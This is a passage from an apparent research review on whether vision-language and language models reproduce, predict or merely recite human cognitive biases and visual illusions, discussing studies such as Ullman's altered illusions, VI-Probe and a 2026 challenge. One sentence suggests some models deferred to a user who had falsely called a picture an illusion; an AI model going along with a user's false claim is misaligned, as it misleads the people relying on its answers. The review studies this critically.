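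The Horizon task also shows that a model can predict most choices well and still miss the effect the experiment was designed to produce. Trying the less familiar machine is worthwhile when many choices remain, because what one learns can guide them. People tried it 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. Given the same histories, the eight models Hou tested predicted changes of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. Exploring isn't a bias, but in tests of bias, too, a model can have a good average prediction score and a B_pred near zero.

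The third game, Mouselab, is about how much information to gather before choosing a route. The model Qwen earned the most by looking at nearly everything, and it predicted people's behavior less accurately than random guessing. But people had to pay for each look and the models didn't, so there was no reason to expect a model that played well to behave like a person.

Hou states that the playing and predicting scores don't come from paired decisions. In the card game, the playing score comes from situations in the model's own games, and the predicting score comes from situations in people's games. These can differ, as when the model has just made three mistakes but the person has just made three correct matches. A paired version would stop a person's game at some point, show the model everything so far, and ask in separate conversations which card is the best choice and which card this person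 will choose. Without pairing, the scores can rank models on the two abilities but can't show that a model knows people will make a particular error and avoids making it.

### Training one model to give both answers

If a model gives the same answer to both questions, it may be unable to distinguish them, or it may not have understood that they differ. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) addressed this with training in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*. They generated 19,000 realistic pictures, half of which contained a color illusion. In one type, two patches have identical colors, but the patch on the brighter background looks darker to most people. Five people judged each picture, and the researchers counted it as an illusion only if it fooled most of them.

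They asked about each picture in two ways, beginning the question with either "based on pixel values" or "based on human perception". At first the choice of phrase made almost no difference to the models' answers. They then trained one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, on illusion pictures with both kinds of question and the appropriate answer to each. The table gives the trained model's answers on new two-patch pictures. The remaining answers matched neither the pixel values nor human perception.

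| Stage | Question | Answers matching the pixels | Answers matching people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixed training | Pixel values | 35.4% | 41.2% |
| Before mixed training | Human perception | 32.4% | 37.4% |
| After mixed training | Pixel values | 83.9% | 6.9% |
| After mixed training | Human perception | 8.1% | 79.0% |

After training, the model behaved like Model A, so a single, fairly small model can report the true colors and predict the illusion in the same picture, depending on the question. The researchers supplied both answers during training, so the result doesn't show that models acquire this ability by themselves. It also doesn't show why the model gave human-like answers before training, because the training may have changed how the model estimates color as well as how it interprets the question.

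A reason that has little to do with illusions may explain why the wording had no effect before the mixed training. To make sure the models could compare colors at all, Mao and colleagues had first trained them on pictures without illusions, adding one phrase, the other, or neither at random. The true answer and the human answer are the same in those pictures, so the models may have learned to ignore the phrase.

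Mao and colleagues have better evidence that a color illusion can shift a system's own estimate. They trained several image classifiers, which process no language, to pick the darker of two rectangles. The classifiers got over 95 percent right on new pictures without illusions, and did worse when the backgrounds created an illusion. They were trained only on rectangles, so these errors don't require captions or any information about human viewers. This doesn't establish that the same process explains the errors of a full vision-language model.

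### Predicting biased choices in a conversation

Pilli and Nallur asked models to predict biased choices that people had made while talking to a chatbot. Their 1,648 participants answered either a few simple questions or a series of demanding ones, and then faced one of six choice problems. Three tested whether the wording of the options changed people's choices. The other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one already has. In one of these, some participants take the role of an assistant professor at a prestigious college who has an offer from a less prestigious one with better job security, while others start at the less prestigious college.

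Each model received a participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice. GPT-4.1's accuracy varied widely between problems. The conversation raised it from 47 to 63 percent on a choice between public transit and driving, and from 62 to 76 percent on an investment decision, but accuracy stayed at 48 percent, about chance, on a choice between restaurants. The participants' own words seem to have contributed little, since accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced their replies with random text.

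Accuracy on individuals doesn't measure B_pred, because a model that always chooses the more popular option will often be right even if it knows nothing about the bias. Pilli and Nallur therefore also compared the size of each bias in the people and in the predictions. Their measure is 0 when the wording or the starting position makes no difference to the choices, and about 3.14 when it changes everyone's choice. The figures below are for GPT-4.1 and for participants who had the simple conversation. In the middle column, the prompt described the model only as a participant in a research study. In the last, it described the model as a human who is "highly susceptible to cognitive biases".

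| Problem | People | Model as a participant | Model as a highly biased human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Transit or car | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| College job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

Answering as an ordinary participant, GPT-4.1 greatly exaggerated three of these four biases, perhaps partly because the task was to predict individuals. Suppose that 60 percent of people choose a job when they already have it, and 40 percent choose it when they don't. The best guess about any one person is that they will stay where they are. A model that always makes this guess will be right 60 percent of the time, but its predictions will show everybody staying. On Pilli and Nallur's scale, the bias would be 0.40 in people and 3.14 in the predictions, even though every guess was the best possible. A better way to measure a model's estimate of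 a bias is to ask it what proportion of people would choose each option.

Predicting the effect of a demanding conversation is a stricter test, because a model can't pass it just by knowing that a bias exists. Among the human participants, a demanding conversation increased the framing effect in the transit problem from 0.23 to 0.57. When GPT-4.1 made predictions as an ordinary participant, the framing effect decreased slightly, from 2.22 to 1.98.

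Newer models didn't necessarily match people better. The six problems and two kinds of conversation made 12 cases. As an ordinary participant, GPT-4.1 matched people on whether they showed a significant bias in nine of those cases, and GPT-5 did so in only four.

The experiment can't separate being subject to a bias from modeling it, because the models had to act as the participant in order to predict the participant's choice. The version closest to asking for the model's own judgment gave GPT-4.1 the choice problem alone, with no role and no conversation. GPT-4.1 still made biased choices and again matched people in nine of the 12 cases, which puts it in the position of Model B. The researchers weren't trying to separate the two. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, a companion paper on status quo bias, Pilli and Nallur (2026) say they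 aim to find out whether models can represent people who have biases, not whether the models have biases themselves. The 1,100 people in that paper appear to be the status quo participants from the larger study, so it shouldn't count as an independent result.

### When a model's own answer leaks into its prediction

People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. If models do this too, a model's answer to "What would most people say?" partly measures its own judgment a second time.

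Choi, Hong and Kim (2025), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four models with stories from the original 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House. In one story, students vote on whether to write their term papers alone or in groups. People who preferred to work alone thought that 67.4 percent of others would too, while people who preferred groups put the figure at 45.9 percent. The difference, 21.5 points, is the false consensus effect. It was 20 points for Claude 3 Opus and only 0.3 for GPT-4. Each model showed a significant effect in three of the four stories, and the effect was usually smaller than in people.

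In this experiment, however, Choi and colleagues assigned the models' choices. They had first let the models choose freely under 40 invented student identities, but the choices were nearly unanimous. GPT-4 preferred to work alone all 40 times. This left too few opposing choices to compare, so the researchers told the models which option they had chosen. They report that they also found the effect in a check using free choices, where there were enough on both sides. The main result therefore shows that a choice written into the prompt can change a model's prediction about other people. That is another reason to ask the two questions in separate conversations, but it is weak evidence that an unstated judgment has the same effect.

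Bose had the same difficulty with a false-consensus test, which failed because it used repeated samples from one model in place of a population, a kind of failure Bose calls "population collapse". Asking a model the same question a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. The original experiment depends on real disagreement between participants, and changing the names and nationalities in the prompt evidently doesn't produce much of it. Researchers could avoid the problem by using many different models, or by using many items and checking whether a single model's predictions vary with its own answers across items.

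*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) used the item-by-item comparison on people. Participants made choices about risk, delayed rewards, sharing and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's, and participants' individual predictions followed their own choices. Their choices on related problems also helped predict what they expected of GPT-4o, which suggests that they were attributing their general preferences to it and not just repeating an answer. The same analysis would work with a language model predicting people, and would be more convincing than a test with assigned choices.

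If own judgments do leak into predictions, the damage to the two-question design is limited. Suppose that a model's prediction is a weighted average of its own answer and its information about people:

prediction = w × own answer + (1 − w) × information about people

Model A's own answer was 102. If it has information that people guess 140, but gives its own answer a quarter of the weight, it will predict 130.5. The gap between its two answers shrinks from 38 to 28.5 but stays in the same direction. By making the two answers more alike, this kind of leakage can make a Model A or a Model C look like Model B. It can therefore hide a dissociation, but it can't create one. A model that looks like Model B may have better information about people than its predictions suggest.

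Similarly, a model whose own answer is correct may make the people it simulates too accurate, because it can't or doesn't set aside what it knows. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4o may have calculated the expected value and then attributed the same calculation to everyone else. An experimenter can check for this by asking the model to predict people's answers to ordinary questions that they often get wrong and that contain no biasing factor. If the model expects people to answer those correctly as well, its low B_pred on the biased items reflects a general overestimate of human accuracy and is weak evidence about what it knows of the particular bias.

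### Roles and reasoning

Both questions are sensitive to details of wording that would hardly matter to a person. Telling GPT-4.1 that it was a highly biased human raised its status quo bias on the investment problem from almost nothing to nearly the maximum, although real people showed hardly any bias on it. A researcher who tested only that prompt might have concluded that the model was extremely biased, when it was following an instruction. Milder phrases, such as "you are a participant" or the promise of a bonus, could also suggest a role. So the question about the model's own judgment should ask for the most accurate answer and mention no study, and the question about people should say who they were and what they saw. Repeating both questions in several wordings also helps, because a difference between B_own and B_pred that reverses when "most people" becomes "a typical person" isn't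 a stable fact about the model.

Reasoning before answering can change a model's own judgment or its prediction of human judgment, sometimes in an unexpected direction. It raised the reliance on expected value in GPT-4o's predictions about gamblers from 0.28 to 0.94, further from the human figure of 0.48. Choi and colleagues had expected reasoning to reduce false consensus. In a story about voting on space research, GPT-4's false consensus effect fell from 20 points to 0.3 when it wrote out its reasoning first. But in a story about signing a release at a supermarket, the effect rose from 8.3 points to 24.5 when GPT-4 reasoned and then reconsidered its reasoning. The same procedure reduced Claude 3 Opus's effect in that story from about 25 points to 2.3.

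The two questions therefore have to be compared under the same conditions. Suppose Model A had counted the beans row by row before giving its own estimate, but had answered the question about people immediately. Its accurate estimate would then reflect careful counting, and its quick estimate might have been 136. Asking both questions with and without reasoning gives four answers for each item. If the model is accurate about the beans only after reasoning, but predicts people's error either way, then the label affects its quick judgments, and it can correct for the effect by reasoning.

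## Illusion pictures altered so that no illusion remains

A model that has memorized the textbook account of the Müller-Lyer figure can answer both of the previous section's questions without comparing the lines. Researchers can detect this by keeping the fins but making one line plainly longer, then checking whether the model still gives the answer for the standard figure.

### Agreement with people as a measure of susceptibility

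Earlier tests used genuine illusions and counted how often a model agreed with people. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes one such test, built from 100 pictures. In one task, a model saw two pictures and said whether the two balls in each had the same color. The balls were identical in both pictures, but in the second their surroundings made them look different to people.

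The researchers counted a model as humanlike if it answered "same" and then "different", and as faithful to reality if it answered "same" both times. They set aside the many cases in which the model got the first picture wrong. Larger models tended to be more humanlike, and the researchers concluded that these models are "more susceptible to visual illusions". The correlation with size on this task is based on four model sizes in each of two families, and it was not statistically significant in either.

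The first picture is a sensible control because it shows that the model can recognize a match. But the two objects were identical in every picture, so a model that had only learned what people say about such pictures would have scored as humanlike, and one that gave the memorized answer "they are really the same" would have counted as faithful to reality.

### Ullman's altered images

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known illusions so that no illusion remained, and called the results illusion-illusions. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, the lines have radically different lengths. His version of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit is an ordinary duck. His version of the grid in which phantom gray spots appear where the white lines cross contains actual gray spots. He also made a simple control image for every illusion except an elephant with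 an unclear number of legs, to check that a model could answer the question at all.

Ullman showed the pictures to eight models with questions such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" and scored each answer 0 or 1. On altered images and controls, a model got 1 for reporting the truth. On genuine illusions, it got 1 either for reporting what people see ("the red circle is bigger") or for explaining the illusion ("it seems bigger, but they are the same size"). Ullman describes this scoring as lenient. A high score on the genuine illusions therefore doesn't show whether a model is subject to the illusions or knows about them, though he wasn't trying to test this.

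Before giving the results, Ullman set out four patterns that might have occurred:

| Who is answering | Genuine illusions | Altered images | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A system that treats anything resembling an illusion as one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A system that no illusion affects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A system that gives the same answer to all three pictures | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

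The third row has a 0 because the score measures resemblance to people, and a system that reports two equal lines as equal isn't responding as people do. The last row is an average because always answering "the blue line" is right for some sets of pictures and wrong for others.

No model matched the human pattern. The three strongest, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, did well on genuine illusions but also described most of the altered images as illusions. The other five were closer to the last row. Ullman then began each question with "In the following visual illusion". The three strongest models called all or nearly all of the altered images illusions, and did worse on the controls. Some of that drop may be deference to the user, who had just told the model something false about the picture.

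Even without the added words, all three strong models described some of the controls as illusions, although Ullman had not designed them to resemble any. For one of these controls, the question was only whether some horizontal lines were crooked or straight. He concluded that these controls were themselves illusion-illusions. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" is close to the usual caption of a famous illusion involving a checkerboard in shadow, and a model might recall the answer from the question alone. If so, a model could still recognize the test from its wording after the inducers are removed from the picture.

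Ullman compares these failures to language models' failures on altered puzzles. In one well-known puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river in a boat too small for all of them. When the puzzle was changed so that the boat could hold all three, which leaves nothing to solve, many models still gave the solution to the original. He thinks the models more likely matched the genuine illusions to similar pictures in their training data than reproduced the failures of human vision. He says he tested only a few illusions and didn't map where the effect begins and ends.

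### Actual and apparent features

Ullman assumed that people would find the altered images easy, and he scored the models' free-form answers himself. Shinozaki and colleagues tested people and used fixed answer options. They also asked two questions about each picture, one about its actual features and one about how it appears. In a genuine Ebbinghaus illusion, surrounding circles make the left of two equal red circles look bigger, so the correct answers are that the circles are the same size and that the left one appears bigger. In what the researchers call a fake illusion, the left circle really is bigger, so it is the correct answer to both questions.

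The researchers showed 52 people a representative selection of the pictures. They dropped their version of the Ponzo illusion because only 28.9 percent of the participants saw a difference in it. This left 14 types of illusion and 28 genuine pictures, each with a fake partner. Every picture also had a control without the inducers.

On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75 percent of the pictures and Claude 3.5 for 60.7 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for people, who often got the actual features wrong. The researchers then looked at the fake partners of the pictures that each model had got entirely right. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

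| Pictures with a real difference | Both answers right | Only the appearance right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fake illusions | 3 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| GPT-4o, inducers removed | 11 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Claude 3.5, fake illusions | 0 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| Claude 3.5, inducers removed | 2 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The usual mistake was to say that the left circle looks bigger but the two are the same size, which is the textbook account of the real illusion. People's most common answer was right for every fake illusion and every control.

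For GPT-4o, recall is a reasonable explanation, because it made this mistake about twice as often when the inducers were present. Recall doesn't explain the mistakes of Claude 3.5, which made them almost as often with nothing around the circles. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to call similar shapes the same. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the model to guess the actual features "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", which hints that appearance and reality will differ. The same instructions didn't mislead people, but they might mislead a model that has learned that such questions usually accompany illusions.

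*IllusionBench*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, includes a set of "trap illusions", classic pictures edited to look similar but have different physical properties. On true-or-false questions, GPT-4o was right 77 percent of the time about classic illusions but only 50 percent about trap illusions, the rate expected from guessing. Two people who answered a sample of the questions averaged 91 percent on the classic illusions and 100 percent on the traps. The trap set is small, with scores that fit a total of 38 questions, and five weaker models all got exactly 52.63 percent, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question. The multiple-choice scores for traps are probably unusable, because for ten of the 12 models they match the scores for color-blindness plates to four decimal places.

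### VI-Probe

These tests used altered images with a single, fixed change. Sun and colleagues built a larger system, VI-Probe, that generates them in graded steps and matches each to a control. It covers 27 illusions of size, color and orientation. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the original picture, in which two orange circles are equal, and ask "Are the two orange circles the same size?" The correct answer is yes.
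2. Make one circle really bigger than the other, at ten levels of strength. The correct answer is now no.
3. Remove the surrounding circles from all of these pictures. This gives two kinds of control, one with equal circles and one with unequal circles.
4. Ask about every picture a second time with the question reversed, so that it asks whether the circles are different. Count the model as correct only if it gets both versions right.

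The last step detects models that answer yes to every question and lowers the score expected from guessing. A model that guesses at random on each question will be right about a quarter of the time. A model that always answers that the circles are equal will score 100 percent on the originals and 0 percent on the altered images.

The researchers tested 15 models this way and summarized each one with a ratio, R:

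R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered illusions| ÷ |accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls|

The top of the fraction is how much accuracy changes when the illusion picture is altered. The bottom is how much it changes when the same alteration is made without the inducers, plus 0.001 so that it can't be zero. Dividing by the bottom is meant to allow for the general difficulty of noticing the change.

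GPT-5 scored 91.72 percent on the original illusions and 4.45 percent on the altered ones. On controls, it scored 96.55 percent with equal targets and 52.24 percent with unequal ones. So the calculation is

R = (91.72 − 4.45) ÷ (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 ÷ 44.31 = 1.97

Altering the picture lowered GPT-5's accuracy almost twice as much when the inducers were present as when they were absent. Sun and colleagues interpret a ratio well above 1 as memory overriding vision, a ratio near 1 as competition between the two, and a ratio below 1 as a sign that the model's basic vision is usually weak.

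GPT-5 scored 4.45 percent, far lower than guessing would produce. It kept labeling the targets as equal, and its accuracy stayed between 0 and 5 percent at every strength of change, including those that people reliably noticed.

The researchers also showed models the inducers alone, such as the Müller-Lyer fins with no lines between them, and asked the usual question about the lines. GPT-5 always answered that the lines were equal. This is some of the study's best evidence of recall, because there were no lines to compare. But the models could answer only yes or no, so a model that noticed the lines were missing could not say so, and might have compared the gaps between the fins instead.

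Whether a model relies on recall also depends on the illusion. Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly for 99 percent of the altered Müller-Lyer figures but for none of the altered Ebbinghaus figures, so it makes little sense to describe a model as relying only on the picture or only on recall.

### What the ratio leaves out

Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to be the opposite of GPT-5, with an R of 0.23. It did slightly better on altered illusions than on originals, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it relies more on what it is shown than on memory. The table compares it with some other models and with an imaginary program that always answers "equal". The last column, which doesn't involve R, shows how many percentage points of accuracy on unequal targets are lost when the inducers are present.

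| | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | R | Loss from inducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 | 21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93 | 15.55 | 89.31 | 24.17 | 0.96 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 | −3.3 |
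| Always "equal" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A low R is not enough to show that a model's answers depend on what the pictures contain. A model that called half of all illusion pictures equal, whatever they contained, would score 50 percent on both kinds of illusion picture and have an R of zero. Haiku's scores look rather like that. Its average over the two kinds is 48.09 percent, the same as GPT-5's. The scores don't prove that Haiku answered this way, because it also gave contradictory answers to 31 percent of the question pairs, and the published figure doesn't separate illusions from controls.

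Haiku may have been subject to the Ebbinghaus illusion. It recognized equal circles as equal in 64 percent of the controls but in none of the originals, where the surrounding circles were present, and a person fooled by the illusion would make the same mistake. Haiku may instead have been repeating what people report, and either explanation would give it a low R. The scores appear to come from only 11 original pictures, and Haiku was never asked which circle was bigger. Reversed images, which Watanabe used later in 2026, are better suited to distinguishing the two explanations.

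The ratio is hardest to interpret when a model does badly on the controls. Qwen3-VL-32B was right on only 24 percent of the altered controls, so it usually called unequal targets equal even when nothing surrounded them. Its R of 0.96 should mean that vision and memory are competing, but the program that always answers "equal" has nearly the same R and has neither vision nor memory. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the ratio is low mainly because its score fell 64 points when the controls were altered. If a model's control scores were both close to 100 percent, the denominator would be nearly zero, and a small effect of the illusion could produce a very large R.

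The absolute values also hide which way the accuracy changed. Sun and colleagues report in their supplement that GPT-4o-mini scored 19.83 percent on original size illusions and 66.94 percent on altered ones. Its R was 1.15, close to GPT-5-Mini's 1.24, although GPT-5-Mini did far better on the originals than on the altered images.

Measuring how much accuracy drops when inducers are added avoids most of these difficulties, and the result supports the conclusion about GPT-5. Surrounding the unequal targets with the parts of a famous illusion reduced its accuracy from 52 percent to 4 percent. Still, 52 percent is a poor score for noticing that two plain shapes differ. Some of the changes were small, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy on these controls fell from about 70 percent to 25 percent as the change grew stronger. A larger difference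 should be easier to see, and they don't explain why it wasn't. Until someone does, the controls are uncertain evidence of what the models can see.

### Telling GPT-5 to ignore what it knows

If memory is overriding vision, an instruction to disregard memory might help. Sun and colleagues told the models to rely on "direct visual perception" and to set aside world knowledge and typical patterns. These are GPT-5's scores on the size illusions:

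| GPT-5, size illusions | Usual question | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illusions | 98.35 | 14.05 | −84.30 |
| Altered illusions | 1.98 | 65.95 | +63.97 |
| Original controls | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| Altered controls | 59.92 | 65.37 | +5.45 |

Sun and colleagues conclude from the gain on altered illusions that GPT-5 could always see the differences, and reported them once it stopped retrieving the remembered answer. That would explain the gain, but not the fall in its score on the original illusions. If GPT-5 was now comparing the circles accurately, it should have recognized equal circles as equal in the original illusions, as it did every time in the controls. Its average over the two kinds of illusion picture fell from 50.2 percent to 40.0 percent.

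There are at least three possible explanations for the drop. GPT-5 may have taken the instruction as a hint that its usual answer was wrong, and switched from "equal" to "different" whenever a picture resembled an illusion. It may have taken "direct visual perception" to mean how the picture looks to a person. Or the inducers may shift its estimate of size. GPT-5 would then be subject to the illusion, and its near-perfect score under the usual question would have hidden this because it was giving a remembered answer.

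I would not choose among these on the present evidence.

The instruction affected Haiku much less, changing its scores on both kinds of illusion picture by less than 5 points. All 15 models date from 2025, so the specific numbers are weak evidence about current models.

### Letting models edit the picture

The DataCV Workshop (2026), a meeting on data for computer vision, turned VI-Probe into a public challenge. Teams had to answer yes-or-no questions about original and altered illusions without training a model, but could write elaborate prompts and give the model tools. The final score averaged the accuracy on originals and the accuracy on altered images, so a program that always answered yes would get 50 percent.

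*Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nine teams. The winner scored 71.67 percent overall, with 81.43 percent on originals and 61.90 percent on altered images. Guo, Wang and colleagues came second with 69.05 percent, using only a prompt that told the model not to estimate lengths or angles, to separate the targets from the background, and to consider the opposite of its first answer. The team with the best score on originals, 83.33 percent, had the worst score on altered images, 34.76 percent, and finished seventh.

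*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, the gold-medal entry, let Gemini models draw lines on a picture, crop parts of it and place the crops side by side. Without these tools, the models were nearly perfect on original images and well below chance on altered ones. When given the tools, a model often drew a straight line in the right place, next to a line that visibly curved, and then reported that the curved line was straight.

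The entry's proposed explanation is that the model's expectations overrode the evidence it had just produced. This is plausible, but a model might be good at placing a line at the right height and still be bad at noticing a slight curve. Ruling that out would require showing the model the same two lines without the background pattern that makes the illusion recognizable.

When Sun and colleagues added alignment marks or grids to the pictures as visual aids, 13 of their 15 models did better on the original versions of size illusions but worse on the altered versions.

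*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90.48 percent on the official test set, with 98.57 percent on original images and 82.38 percent on altered ones. The paper says this earned second place, half a point behind the winner, but that placement doesn't match the ranking Guo and colleagues published.

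Zha and colleagues edit each picture before giving it to the model. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, a program extracts the two orange circles, discards everything around them, flips one half of the picture and lays it over the other. If the circles differ in size, a ring appears at the edge, and the model's task is to detect whether there is a ring. Zha and colleagues argue that the editing prevents the model from recognizing the illusion and so forces it to use the visual input. But the editing also makes the task much easier, because the model no longer has to compare circles at a distance, and their experiments don't separate the two effects.

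For the Müller-Lyer figure, they changed the prompt but not the picture, telling the model to answer "equal" unless the difference was "truly dramatic". This helps if altered pictures in the test tend to have large differences. It gives the model a better rule for passing the test, but that rule may have little to do with whether the fins affect its estimate of length.

### From the altered image back to the original

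Many of these researchers draw a conclusion about genuine illusions from failures on altered ones. The full argument would go like this:

1. Without the inducers, the model can tell that two targets differ.
2. With the inducers, it says that the same two targets are equal.
3. So it recognized the famous picture and gave the remembered answer.
4. The original illusion resembles the famous picture at least as closely.
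5. So the model answered the original from memory too.
6. So the model is not subject to the illusion.

The first premise is false for some models. Claude 3.5 and several of the Qwen models called different shapes the same with or without inducers. A remembered illusion can't explain their failures on altered images, because they fail just as badly when the inducers are absent and there is no illusion.

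Where the first two premises hold, as they do for GPT-5 at least some of the time, recall is a good explanation but not the only one. Extra circles or fins might simply make the comparison harder, and the model might say "equal" when it is unsure. The obvious check is to surround the targets with an equal amount of unfamiliar clutter. If accuracy drops as far as it does with the real inducers, the model needn't have recognized anything. GPT-5's answers about lines that weren't there count against this alternative, as do cases in which a model names the illusion that the altered picture resembles. I think the third step is sound for GPT-5 on the Müller-Lyer figure, where it correctly judged 55 percent of the unequal bare lines but only 1 percent of the same lines with fins.

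Inferring how a model handles the original image from its response to the altered one is less secure. The response to an altered image shows whether the model used a remembered answer or an accurate comparison, because the two disagree. Both give the same answer on the original, where the lines really are equal, so the response doesn't show which one the model used. The model might also do both, with either enough to produce the answer. It is fair to presume that a model that gives the remembered answer when the two conflict also relies on memory when they agree. But this concerns only which method usually determines the answer, and leaves open what the model would have answered by comparing the lines.

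Giving the familiar answer to an altered picture doesn't show that a model is free of the original illusion. Ullman remarks that someone who knows the checkerboard illusion might glance at the altered version and say that the two squares are equally bright. That person has answered wrongly from memory but is still subject to the real illusion. Similarly, the fins could distort a model's estimate of length even if the model gives a memorized answer instead. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* argues that the models haven't inherited human illusions, because people can be fooled in either direction while the models' mistakes all go one way. This is good evidence that the mistakes come from something other than a human illusion. It doesn't exclude a distortion that the answers conceal, and some networks never trained on text do make illusion-like errors.

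A correct answer to an altered image is evidence against recall, but it can't distinguish a model that is subject to the illusion from one that isn't. If one line is much longer and the fins also make it look longer, a person who is fully subject to the illusion will answer correctly. If the fins instead make the longer line look shorter, they may hide the difference, and a model that calls the lines equal could be reporting a distorted estimate rather than a memory. An experimenter therefore has to choose a change that people can still see with the fins in place, as Sun and colleagues did at their stronger levels.

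GPT-5's remembered answer to the original illusion is that the lines are equal, which is the correction textbooks give after describing the illusion. People see the lines as unequal, so this answer is neither evidence that the fins shifted the model's estimate nor a prediction of what people see. Under the scoring that Zhang, Pan and colleagues used in 2023, a model that gave this answer would have counted as faithful to reality. GPT-5 would probably have been classified that way even though it was wrong about almost every altered image.

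Shinozaki and colleagues asked models how the figure looks, to check whether those that recite the correction also know this, and the models usually answered correctly. But the left circle looks bigger in both the fake illusion and the genuine one, so a model can get this answer right from memory as well. Altering the picture so that the other circle looks bigger would make the test more informative.

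## Asking how a picture looks, asking what is true, and stating the answer

People still see the Müller-Lyer illusion after measuring the lines, which suggests a test for models. The experimenter can tell a model that the lines are equal, ask which one looks longer, and check whether the model still picks the line that looks longer to people.

### Why persistence is informative in people

Pylyshyn, in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999), argues that illusions persist because knowledge can't influence every mental process. He calls a process cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs and goals can change its output in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because a solver who learns a new fact may fill in different letters. He argues that early vision, the stage that works out the shapes and surfaces in front of us, is cognitively impenetrable.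 Believing that two lines are equal doesn't make them look equal, even though the belief is about their length.

One line still looks longer after the viewer learns that it isn't, so the illusion must come from something other than a mistaken belief about its length. This reasoning assumes that a person who says how the lines look is describing her own experience.

Even with people, it isn't always safe to assume that a report describes how something looks. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, discuss a finding that people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who had thrown a light one did. In a later experiment that varied the instructions, the effect appeared when people reported how far away they felt the target was, taking nonvisual factors into account, but not when they reported how far away it visually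 appeared. The original participants were probably judging the distance rather than describing how it looked.

An illusion that persists can still be weakened. Brosvic, Farrelly and colleagues found in *Nonequivalent roles for motor and visual feedback in the Müller-Lyer* that visual feedback reduced the Müller-Lyer illusion by 38 percent. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (2025) compared experts and non-experts on lines that actually differed in length. When the difference was 28 to 36 percent, experts were right 96 percent of the time and non-experts 87 percent, but the groups did about equally well on smaller differences. Practice may therefore weaken an illusion, but learning the answer alone doesn't make the lines look equal.

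### Three versions of each picture and eight wordings

Watanabe ran the test in October 2026 on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model answered both with and without thinking (reasoning before the answer).

The pictures were new drawings of 25 classic illusions, with varied colors, sizes and positions. Each illusion had three versions:

- The normal version showed the illusion.
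- In the reversed version, the inducers favored the other answer. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for instance, the fins changed places, so the other line should look longer.
- The control version had no inducers.

Watanabe made four drawings of each version, which gives 25 × 3 × 4 = 300 images. For 11 of the illusions, two of the four control drawings contained a real difference of 10 percent, to check that the models could detect one.

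Reversal moved the illusion to the other side only in the 13 illusions where the question is a comparison between two things. For the other 12, the question is yes-or-no, such as whether some lines look parallel, and the reversed versions were other forms of the illusion with the same expected answer. In the Hering figure, for example, a background of radiating lines makes two straight lines appear to bow outward. In the reversed version they appear to bow inward, so they look bent in both.

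Each model received eight wordings of the question about every image. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they worked like this:

| Wording | What the model is told | What it is asked |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The line that should look shorter is really slightly longer | Which line looks longer? |
| Neutral | Nothing | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | Not to be fooled by appearances | Which line looks longer? |
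| Physical fact | Nothing | Which line is actually longer? |
| Illusion | The picture is an illusion | Which line looks longer? |
| Kind | It is an illusion of length | Which line looks longer? |
| Name | The name of the illusion | Which line looks longer? |
| Truth | The lines are the same length | Which line looks longer? |

Every wording had three paraphrases, and the model answered each paraphrase 16 times, always in a new conversation and with a single word such as "top", "bottom" or "same". That makes 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each combination of model and thinking setting, or 460,800 in total.

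### Two ways of counting

Counting illusion answers alone would be misleading. After stating the truth, the prompt asked "Even so, which line looks longer?", which encourages the model to pick a line. A model that always picked "top" would appear to see the illusion whenever the inducers favored the top line.

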